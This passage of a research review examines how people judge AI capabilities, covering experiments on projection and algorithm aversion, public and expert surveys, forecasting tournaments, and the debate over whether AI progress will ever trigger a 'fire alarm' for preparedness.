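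Their average forecast for ChatGPT in mathematics was 80%, almost exactly right, but they overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

To test how people revise forecasts, the researchers also had participants estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved a particular hard question, then estimate again after seeing its result on a different question. By the study's regression estimates, a success on one of the hardest questions raised forecasts about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy question lowered them only about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

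In MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux described the pattern as overreacting to "both hard successes and easy mistakes". His example of an easy mistake is a language model that can't count the r's in "strawberry", although such models can solve very difficult mathematical problems. In this experiment, however, projection distorted beliefs more in ChatGPT's favour than against it. Participants always had to forecast a hard question, so a result on another hard question may have seemed more relevant to them, which may explain part of the difference.

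### What people do with a wrong belief

In another experiment, 117 participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either an AI or a random person, and saw after each problem whether the one they chose had solved it. The AI solved 66% of both the grade-school and the high-school problems, while people solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones. Participants then decided who should do ten more problems of each kind.

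The best plan is to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones, which yields an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Giving everything to the AI yields 13.2, and giving everything to people yields 10.1. In this setting, never using the AI loses 4.3 correct answers compared with the best plan, more than three times the 1.2 lost by always using it.

When Dreyfuss and Raux introduced the AI as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if typed by a person, 34% of participants gave it every problem. When they called it a "black box", only 15% did. The researchers think a humanlike presentation encourages people to assume that AI finds the same problems hard as people do, so those who saw Morgan do well on hard problems trusted it with easy ones too. Overuse was also higher with Morgan in an earlier round with 309 people, but the black-box description did not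 lead more of them to the best plan, perhaps because many misjudged which problems people find hard.

The theory also implies that a low opinion of AI can last indefinitely, however good the AI becomes, because someone who gives it no work never sees a result that could change their mind. Someone who overuses it at least keeps seeing its mistakes. People also hear about AI from colleagues and the news, but this can change their minds only if they believe what they hear.

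### Parents and a chatbot's strange mistakes

Dreyfuss and Raux ran their field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked. When it goes wrong, it usually gives a good answer to a different question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or a discussion of baby food brands. Both answers are useless, but it is easier to imagine a person giving the first.

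The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents five real exchanges with the chatbot Dewey, three with helpful answers and two with useless ones. For half the parents, the useless answers were mistakes that a person might make. The other half saw stranger mistakes that other parents had rated as equally useless. The parents then chose between links to the chatbot and to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who saw the humanlike mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones.

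Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used Dewey. Because these numbers are so small, the effect on actual use is much less certain than the effect on which link parents chose.

The parents weren't necessarily wrong to be put off by a strange mistake. Dewey answers most questions well, and its matching program measures similarity differently from people, so one strange mistake doesn't mean that its other answers are bad. But the parents didn't know how Dewey worked. If bad chatbots make strange mistakes more often than good ones, a parent who knows nothing else about a chatbot is right to be put off by such a mistake. We can't tell from this experiment whether bad chatbots do, because it compared mistakes by a single chatbot. Dreyfuss and Raux say that projection, or starting from what we know about people, may be entirely rational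 for someone who knows little about a particular AI.

If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that AI is a "strange intelligence", though, even excellent systems will keep making such mistakes, and people who learn this should infer less from the mistakes.

### When easy mistakes did not matter more

A preregistered experiment by Anthis, Cha and colleagues, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (April 2026), found much less evidence of projection. The researchers showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents.

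The researchers tested four hypotheses, the last of them in two versions:

| Hypothesis | Result |
| --- | --- |
| More errors lower the bids | Held: average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors |
| Errors on easy tasks lower bids more than errors on hard tasks | Did not hold: 23 against 25 cents, a gap that chance could easily produce |
| That gap is wider after several errors than after one | Did not hold |
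| Three easy errors do at least as much damage as five hard ones, within a margin of 5 cents | Held |
| One easy error does at least as much damage as three hard ones, within the same margin | Narrowly failed |

Only one comparison of easy and hard errors succeeded, and it supports projection weakly because its 5-cent margin was generous. Going from one error to five lowered bids by just 6 cents in total, so the margin could cover most of the effect of four extra errors.

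Participants don't seem to have overreacted to errors in general, either. When success pays 50 cents, a tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth 45 cents a try, and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25. If participants had expected the tool to do as well for them as in the demonstration, their bids should have dropped by about 20 cents between the best and worst conditions, but they dropped by only 6. However, participants had to write their own descriptions, and some may have bid low because they doubted they could write good ones.

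The two sets of experiments may have produced different results because their participants saw different amounts of evidence. In the mathematics experiment, people saw a single result before revising their forecast, so they needed some rule for generalising from it. In the diagram experiment, they saw ten results in rough order of difficulty, followed by a summary. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an unhumanlike pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. People accept, for example, that a calculator is very good at arithmetic and can't do anything else.

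The diagram experiment could also have missed an effect smaller than about 5 cents, the gap its sample was sized to detect. Participants did rate AI as less useful to them after errors on easy diagrams than after errors on hard ones, so people's opinion of AI may fall after an easy mistake even if they would pay much the same to use it. In an unplanned analysis, easy errors also lowered bids among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, but only when the tool had failed five times. It would make sense for people who know less about AI to rely more on what they know about humans, but a new experiment is needed to confirm this finding.

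### Algorithm aversion, and blaming one AI for another's mistake

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey gave the name "algorithm aversion" to people's tendency to lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. Many of their participants preferred a human forecaster even after seeing the algorithm do better. This effect depends on seeing the algorithm perform, whereas the AI-label penalty can appear as soon as people learn that an AI wrote a poem.

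Algorithm aversion is not universal. Other researchers have found algorithm appreciation, a preference for a machine's advice over a person's, for example when people estimate a number. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reviews these findings and notes one experiment in which people did not turn against an algorithm that could learn. This exception is sensible because, unlike a fixed program, one that learns may not repeat its mistake.

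Longoni and her colleagues asked whether people also hold one algorithm's failure against other algorithms. In one of their 13 preregistered studies (3,724 participants in total), people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32 after a faulty calculation. Half read that an algorithm had made the calculation, and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely another algorithm was to make wrong calculations for Kentucky, and the second group rated how likely another person was to do so. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

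Longoni and colleagues found similar gaps in a nationally representative sample and among people who work in technology. In another study, participants took a 16-question test on AI and algorithms, and those who did well generalised from the failure about as much as those who did badly. So teaching people how AI works may not be enough to stop them from generalising in this way.

The researchers think people generalise because they see algorithms as alike. Participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another than people are, and this difference statistically accounted for most of the effect. When the researchers told some participants that the algorithm belonged to a varied group, the effect disappeared. This counts against algorithm aversion as the explanation, since someone who distrusts algorithms should distrust a varied group of them too.

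How unreasonable this is depends on what the systems share. State agencies buy their software from different companies or write their own, so a bug in Arkansas's software is little evidence of a bug in Kentucky's. Language models are more alike, because their developers use similar methods and much of the same public text. If one new model makes up a legal case, it makes sense to check whether its competitors do too. Judging a 2026 model by a mistake ChatGPT made in 2023 makes much less sense. Longoni and colleagues studied simple government software, not successive versions of a chatbot, but someone who thinks of all AI as one thing could easily judge a new chatbot by an old one's mistakes.

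### Evidence that people overrate AI

If people think that AIs are all alike, they may also give one AI credit for another's success. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found a related belief about a single AI's abilities. In January 2023, they had 203 people answer sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person.

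Participants who never saw the actual scores expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3.0 points out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Other participants saw the actual scores after every set. The researchers had chosen AIs and people who did about equally well on each topic, so these participants could have learned that the AI was no better. After 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 points above equally accurate people, and the less accurate AIs about 0.2 points above.

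They also expected the AI to perform more evenly across the four topics than a person would, even after seeing results that showed otherwise. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. Like projection, it can make people overrate an AI where it is weak and underrate it where it is strong.

The 3-point lead that people expected in early 2023 was too high for the AIs in that experiment, which the researchers had deliberately matched to people. It would probably be too low for a good model today.

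*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence that people overrate AI. It reports three preregistered studies with 2,691 people, using short tasks such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you message. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another group did them. On average, people expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5. On the easier half of the tasks, people who used it took 10 seconds longer than people who worked alone.

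People accurately predicted how long they would take on their own, but they underestimated how long they would take with AI, guessing 43 seconds when it took 86. They spent more than half of that time writing the prompt.

Using the chatbot didn't correct the belief. People who had done two tasks with it chose it for 44.5% of later easy tasks, compared with 27.7% among those who had done the first two alone. The chatbot group was also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. Habit could explain part of this, since people made the choice immediately after the first two tasks.

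Yu and colleagues measured how much time a chatbot saves, not how capable it is. GPT-4o can add 27 and 56 almost instantly, but typing the question still takes time. The chatbot may have improved the work slightly, because the researchers discarded as wrong or careless 4.7% of the answers people gave alone and only 2.3% of those they gave with AI. Someone could overestimate how much time a chatbot saves them on a thank-you note and still not know that a similar system can prove a theorem.

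### From school problems to major advances

None of these experiments asked people to judge a major advance. For such an advance, Dreyfuss and Raux's theory seems at first to predict the opposite of dismissal. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is about as hard as any task, so someone who assumes that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI should conclude from a proof by Claude that it can do almost anything.

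Participants in the mathematics experiment knew that the answers were ChatGPT's and whether they were right, but in public disputes people can doubt both where an answer came from and whether it is correct. A teacher who sees a perfect olympiad solution from a pupil who can't do long division will suspect copying, usually with good reason. Suppose the teacher thinks there is a 2% chance that any given pupil would copy, and a 0.1% chance that this one could solve the problem honestly. The teacher should then be about 95% sure that the pupil copied. But if the pupil's chance of solving it honestly was actually 10%, the probability of copying is only about 17%.

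Someone who has watched a chatbot miscount the letters in "strawberry" may reason like this teacher when they hear that AI has solved a famous problem. They would accuse the machine of cheating because they had underestimated it, not to protect human pride. This is a conjecture, because the experiments measured forecasts, trust and use but not suspicions of cheating. It fits Kasparov's reasoning in 1997, when he suspected human help because he thought he knew what a machine would not play.

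ChatGPT 3.5 got about a fifth of the easiest school questions wrong, but much better models have since replaced it. If people dismiss AI mainly because they see it fail at easy tasks, dismissal should decline among those who use current models and last longest among those who tried a chatbot once in 2023 and gave up. Better models should instead increase dismissal if it comes mainly from wounded pride.

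## Surveys and forecasts of who underrates AI, and by how much

Experiments can show how a person comes to underrate AI, but not how many people do. Polls could show that, but most measure something else, such as whether people expect AI to be good for society. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) calls Americans "deeply skeptical of AI". In its February survey of 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 16% a positive one. But 63% also said AI was advancing too quickly, which people would be unlikely to say if they thought it didn't work.

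A sceptical answer can mean that the respondent thinks AI can't do much today, that it won't be able to do much in future, or that it will do harm. Some people may expect harm because they think AI will be powerful. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told Wiblin that one of the public's fears is that AI is fundamentally uncontrollable. Familiarity doesn't produce approval. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet those under 30 are the most likely to expect AI to harm society. To find out whether people underrate AI, we need to ask them what they think it can do.

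### Agreement about today, disagreement about 2030

In October 2026, Anthropic published *The AI Expectations Gap*, which compares its staff's expectations of AI with the public's. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults in August, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. Among the staff polled, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

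Anthropic's staff are not a neutral standard for judging who underrates AI. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* points out that the company sells Claude in a market where a firm's value depends largely on what people expect AI to do. People who expect little of AI are also unlikely to apply for a job at Anthropic.

The two groups nearly agreed about the present, especially on complex tasks. About a quarter of each thought a current system could already design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. They disagreed more about the future: nine in ten staff thought AI would manage such a study by 2027, but only 38% of the public did. Both groups could be wrong about the present, but their similar answers mean that if the public underrates today's AI on these tasks, the people who build it do too.

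The answer closest to outright dismissal in the study is "never". Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public said AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of the staff for any task. Even this answer is ambiguous. Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. One respondent might say that AI had already made a Nobel-level discovery, while another might say that two people had made it using a computer.

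Some people do change their minds. When Morning Consult surveyed another 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen five points, to 44%. Chance would rarely produce a rise that big in samples this large. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof that month, but there was a lot of other AI news too, and the polls don't show which news changed people's minds.

The staff also expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while US workers expected 28%. Part of that gap probably reflects real differences between jobs, since a chatbot can't do physical work such as mending a roof. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* reports that skilled tradespeople and workers in production and transport gave the lowest estimates.

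### Where experts and the public differ

In a broader comparison in 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 people who had written or presented work at AI conferences (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*).

| Belief | Experts | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Today's AI would do better than professionals at driving people around | 51% | 19% |
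| Today's AI would do better than professionals at writing songs | 16% | 14% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to make people more productive within 20 years | 74% | 17% |
| AI will mean fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| AI will mean fewer jobs for teachers | 31% | 43% |
| AI will mean fewer jobs overall | 39% | 64% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years | 20% | 35% |

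The public rated current AI far lower on driving than experts did, and no more than 26% thought it would beat professionals at any task Pew asked about. This differs from the near-agreement in Anthropic's study, perhaps because Pew asked about other tasks two years earlier. Pew also asked whether AI would do better than a professional, which is harder than doing as well.

In the rest of the table, the public expected more job losses and more harm from AI than the experts did. The public was also readier to believe that AI would think for itself: 40% thought this likely within 20 years, while 48% of the experts thought it unlikely. These answers don't fit the idea that the public simply expects less of AI. Someone who believes that a program will soon have a mind of its own but won't make anyone more productive is both overrating and underrating it.

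The productivity gap also looks wider than it is, because the figures leave out everyone who answered "somewhat likely". Pew could not weight its expert sample to match the whole profession, so the expert results describe only those who replied.

Surveys that cover other countries mostly measure feelings about AI. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, and that concern was lower in many of 24 other countries. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, an AI interviewer questioned 80,508 people in 159 countries. The Indian Express' *Anthropic study reveals what users expect from AI and what worries them* describes respondents from India, Brazil and Israel as largely positive, and those from Germany, South Korea and the United Kingdom as more sceptical. The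 respondents were all Claude users who had agreed to an interview, so they can't be taken to represent their countries. Neither study shows that people in Germany think AI is less capable than people in India do.

### Forecasts that have come due

To say that somebody underrated AI, we need a prediction that events can prove wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute collected many in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants included subject experts and superforecasters (people who have done unusually well in forecasting contests). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their predictions on the 38 questions whose answers are now known.

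Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

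| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event that a good forecaster gives a 2.3% chance will still happen about once in every 43 such forecasts, but four surprises in the same direction are harder to explain as bad luck. The four questions weren't independent, because faster progress in language models would raise the results on all of them. It is fairer to say that both groups made one large mistake about the speed of that progress, and that the superforecasters' was larger. If the questions had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four outcomes would happen, and the experts' about one in 500.

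The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Superforecasters may have done worse on AI because of the habits that make them good at other questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) notes that they have stayed accurate for years in geopolitical contests. Most of the wars and coups that people worry about in a given year don't happen, so predicting little change in geopolitics is usually right. This explanation is a guess, but individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that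 extended the current trend.

The tournament included a sample of educated members of the public, who were much less accurate than the other participants. That result combines every subject, so we can't tell from it whether they underrated AI. We also can't use the tournament to decide whose estimates of long-term risk to trust, because those estimates had almost no relation to accuracy on the short-term questions.

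### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now repeatedly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of its survey from April 20 to May 11. In one question, the institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

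Those dates are easy to misread because they are conditional. The institute first asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked for the year, assuming that happened. An expert who gives the median answers therefore puts the chance at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065. The chance passes 50% somewhere between those years, later than the headline date.

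A question about software is easier to score. The evaluator METR estimates the length of the tasks a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The best model's figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

| Group | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Year the figure reaches 8 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
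| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That figure was already above the public's forecast for December and just below the other two forecasts.

The public's two answers are also hard to reconcile. People expected the figure to double from 1.5 hours to 3 in about eight months, but then to take ten years to go from 3 hours to 8. That is only about 1.4 doublings, or roughly seven years per doubling. The experts' answers imply a slowdown too, to about one doubling every two and a half to three years. A slowdown is possible, and the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person. Still, the gap resembles the pattern in Anthropic's study, where the public and the staff nearly agreed about what AI could do now but disagreed about how fast it would improve.

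All three groups have since raised their expectations. In mid-2025, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Nine months later, the average among people who answered both times had risen by 0.39 for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public. The superforecasters, who had been furthest below the experts in 2022, moved the most. One upward revision is a reasonable response to surprising news, but having to revise upward every year would mean that their forecasts were regularly too low.

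On the abilities we can score, experts and superforecasters erred in the same direction, and in 2026 the public gave the most cautious answers of the three groups.

In one early question, the panel had to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's*... objects that there was no "none of these" option. Anyone who expected less than the slow scenario would have had to pick it anyway, which makes the panel look more bullish than it was. The Forecasting Research Institute also revised its report after a reader showed that it had misdescribed what one question asked, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

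### Forecasts that were too bullish

In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 40 years later. People who remember forecasts like this have good reason to be somewhat skeptical of new ones.

One recent bullish forecast came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in May 2025 that AI could push US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. IBTimes UK's *Sugarcoating the Risk* reports that Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, found no sign of this in July 2026. Unemployment stood at 4.2% in June, and it had not risen faster in the occupations where people use Claude most to automate tasks. The one-year mark has passed without the rise Amodei described, but the five-year mark is not until May 2030.

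Amodei's forecast was about AI's effect on the economy rather than its performance on tests. Employers may take years to adopt a system that works, so a person could have predicted the Olympiad gold correctly and still been badly wrong about unemployment.

Bullish forecasters have also had to move their dates. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, describes extremely fast AI progress. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that three researchers connected with the scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, pushed back their dates for human-level AI during 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland then brought theirs forward again in 2026. Everyone in the comparison who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but the reversals show that the most bullish forecasters also find the speed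 of progress hard to judge.

### Professional stakes

The most common sociological explanation is that people belittle AI when it threatens their profession, which would be a form of the boundary-work that mathematicians' critics suspected. The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most* reports on a survey of about 9,700 Claude users that seems to fit this explanation. Users with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. But employers tend to give beginners the routine work, so both groups may have described their own jobs accurately.

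Other data count against the idea that threatened workers protect themselves by denying what AI can do, which would make the most exposed workers the least worried. According to The Indian Express' *Software engineers more nervous over AI-driven job loss than teachers*, another survey of Claude users found that worry was highest in jobs where Claude does the most work. Claude sorted the answers in that survey, which left out people who refuse to use AI. A sample of 51,993 Americans that Anthropic drew from the pollster YouGov didn't exclude them. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that 64% of that sample worried about people losing jobs to AI, and that worry grew with education. The early-career mathematicians who feared for their futures fit the same pattern.

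People seem to make an exception for themselves. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Americans expected AI to cause job losses but that workers didn't think their own jobs would disappear. These beliefs can both be correct, so they don't necessarily show denial. If AI eliminates one job in ten, for example, nine in ten workers will be right to think theirs is safe.

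Individual cases are easier to find than group data. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that AI models now match superforecasters. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the comparison uses human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI models keep improving. The company has an obvious financial interest, but it is right that an old human baseline is a weak test.

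Having a stake in AI can also raise people's estimates of it. In Pew's 2024 survey, 63% of experts in private companies expected AI to benefit the country, compared with 55% of those at universities. That gap is small next to the 27-point gap between male and female experts on the same question, and the question measured whether experts approved of AI rather than how capable they thought it was.

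### Political identity and distrust of companies

There is much less evidence that people discount AI because of their politics. The party differences that Pew highlights concern regulation and trust. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that Democrats had become the more sceptical. The presidency had changed parties in between, so respondents were probably reacting more to who was in office than to AI. To show that politics affects estimates of AI's ability, a pollster would have to ask supporters of each party to predict AI's results on the same tests.

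Distrust of AI companies can't explain much of the 32-point gap over driving, although a person who thinks a company lies will also doubt its announcements. McClain and colleagues found that 55% of the experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, a difference of only four points. Republicans and Democrats were equally distrustful.

Distrust could still matter within each group. Researchers could test this by comparing the predictions of people who trust the companies with those of people who don't, after allowing for how much they know.

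### Experience with older or free models

Experience has the best support of the four explanations. In Anthropic's study, 56% of Americans who regularly use AI at work thought that by 2030 it would be able to do at least seven of eight listed tasks, which ranged from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, compared with 28% of people who had never tried it. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, who survey workers about their use of AI, similarly conclude that people learn how far it could replace their labour by using it, and that they form beliefs about displacement well before any jobs are lost.

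Regular use can't explain the whole gap, because 96% of Anthropic's staff gave the same answer, 68 points more than among people who had never tried AI. Use accounts for at most 28 of those points, or about 41%. The true share is surely smaller, since people who expect a lot from AI have more reason to start using it. Occupation doesn't explain the rest either. Regular users in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do 40% of their work by 2030, while the staff expected 75%.

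The narrower claim, that sceptics have only tried an old or free model, is mostly an assertion. Pew's 2026 survey found that 44% of adults use ChatGPT and 6% use Claude, but "ChatGPT" covers everything from a free version somebody tried once to the strongest model OpenAI sells. To test the claim, a pollster would have to record which version each person used, how recently and what for.

TecnoAndroid raises a good objection to any explanation based on access. If Anthropic's staff were more bullish because they use better models, they should also have rated current AI more highly, but on complex tasks their ratings were barely higher. One possible answer is that staff, who often try models before release, see one model replace another, and that could teach them more about the speed of improvement than about today's level. If so, a year of regular use should raise people's forecasts more than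 a single afternoon with the best model. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Experience also doesn't explain all avoidance of chatbots. Pew Research Center (2026) asked people who don't use them why, and common reasons included lack of interest and worries about privacy and accuracy. Of these, only doubts about accuracy are a judgement of ability. A person can think a chatbot is very capable and still not want to share private information with it.

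### Ignorance, caution or denial

Three people might tell a pollster that AI won't make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, each for a different reason. One hasn't heard about the Navier–Stokes proof. Another knows about it but remembers Simon's forecast and thinks three years is too soon. The third said in September that the proof must contain an error, and still says so although Lean has checked it. Only the third is in denial, but the poll records the same answer from all three.

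A survey could separate ignorance, caution and denial by asking more questions. A short quiz on recent AI results would identify people who hadn't heard about them. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no would reveal caution, since 40% is a very different judgement from 1%. To find denial, the pollster would have to ask for a reason, show the respondent a fair test of that reason, and ask for the forecast again.

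Repeated surveys provide partial evidence. Members of the public on the institute's panel raised their rating of AI's importance by less than the experts and superforecasters did. This may not reflect a refusal to learn, since they may have seen less of the news or had different reasons for their first answer. The rating also concerns AI's effect on society, so someone could become much more impressed by its abilities without changing their rating.

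Some poll answers may not be sincere estimates. People who dislike AI companies can express that by giving a low number, and enthusiasts can give a high one, since neither group is penalized for being wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux rewarded their participants for accurate predictions of ChatGPT's results, which gave them a reason to say what they believed. A national pollster could likewise reward accurate predictions of how a model will do on new problems the following month.

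## Whether dismissing AI gains weakens preparedness and policy

People who think dismissal is dangerous usually believe it makes governments start preparing late. In their view, people find a reason why each new AI achievement doesn't count, so none ever convinces them that the technology has become powerful enough to prepare for. Voters therefore don't press governments to act.

Any of these steps could fail. People might dismiss an achievement and still want strict laws, or take it seriously and do nothing. Governments might also act without waiting for the public.

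### Why no achievement may ever serve as an alarm

The best-known version of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that nothing short of AGI itself will make everyone agree that AGI is close.

He starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. The psychologists also tested eight groups of three students with no actors, and five groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

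If each of the three people in a group had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone (75%), at least one would have reported it in 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, of groups. Only 38% of groups reported it, which is what we would expect if each person's chance of acting had dropped to about 15%. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is very large.

Yudkowsky thinks each student tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, so they all saw only people who looked calm. He thinks a fire alarm solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He considers the alarm itself weak evidence of fire, since he can't remember one that turned out to be real and smoke under a door is a better sign.

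He argues that AI has no equivalent because people can always dispute what an achievement means. He doesn't attribute this to prejudice, because a program that did something impressive in 1974 most likely used an easy shortcut nobody had noticed. The first tasks AI masters will therefore tend to be ones whose difficulty people had overestimated, and he counts chess among them. AlphaGo impressed him more because its methods were more general, but he concedes that anyone could say Go had turned out to be easy too.

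He also doubts that experts would notice in time. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. At a conference where well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One predicted that no program would reach 80% or 90% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, where the best score was then 50% or 60%. A paper soon reported about 70%, which was still below the predicted limit but probably much closer to it than the researcher had expected.

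This shows that the panel's confidence had very little basis, but it doesn't show that AGI was near. There would be no alarm whether AGI was five years away or fifty. To justify starting early, Yudkowsky needs another argument, and he borrows one from Stuart Russell, who argues that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, we would begin planning today.

### Do people need an alarm?

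Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, agrees that people hide their fear to avoid embarrassment, but denies that they usually need an alarm to overcome that embarrassment (Grace, 2021). She points to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a person surrounded by calm actors did not leave, even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited until someone in a vest told them to go.

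In Grace's experience, groups escape danger more gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another goes to look, and the worry grows or fades as they learn more. Embarrassment slows this down but doesn't stop it. She gives the example of the ozone layer. A few worried scientists investigated, and the US National Academy of Sciences backed their hypothesis in 1976. Two years later, the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing the harmful gases, well before researchers reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985. Biologists similarly agreed on limits for early genetic engineering at the Asilomar conference in 1975, after a few of them had raised concerns and others had objected.

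A commenter on a repost of *Beyond fire alarms* replied that there is remarkably little evidence of people coordinating well before a danger arrives, and cited COVID-19 as a counterexample. The response to ozone depletion is a reasonable answer, though an easier case than most, because manufacturers could replace the gases in spray cans fairly cheaply. Both sides are picking examples, and nobody seems to have counted how often societies prepared for threats that experts disagreed about.

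Yudkowsky expected people to stay about as uncertain as they were until very near the end, whereas Grace expected concern to build up with the evidence. Concern has grown a great deal since 2017, which favours Grace on this point. But Yudkowsky also allowed that a flood of alarming results might unnerve even sceptics shortly before AGI, so someone who thinks AGI is now close could say he was right about that.

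Grace's most useful observation is that people build fire alarms. They decide in advance how much smoke should set one off, and they drill children to leave when they hear it. A government could do the same for AI by writing down what it will do if a model passes a particular test. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay sensibly adds that anyone who names such a test should also say how much warning it would give.

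### People can want rules for a technology they doubt

According to the sequence that worries Yudkowsky's readers, people who discount AI will not ask for action. American polls from 2026 don't support this.

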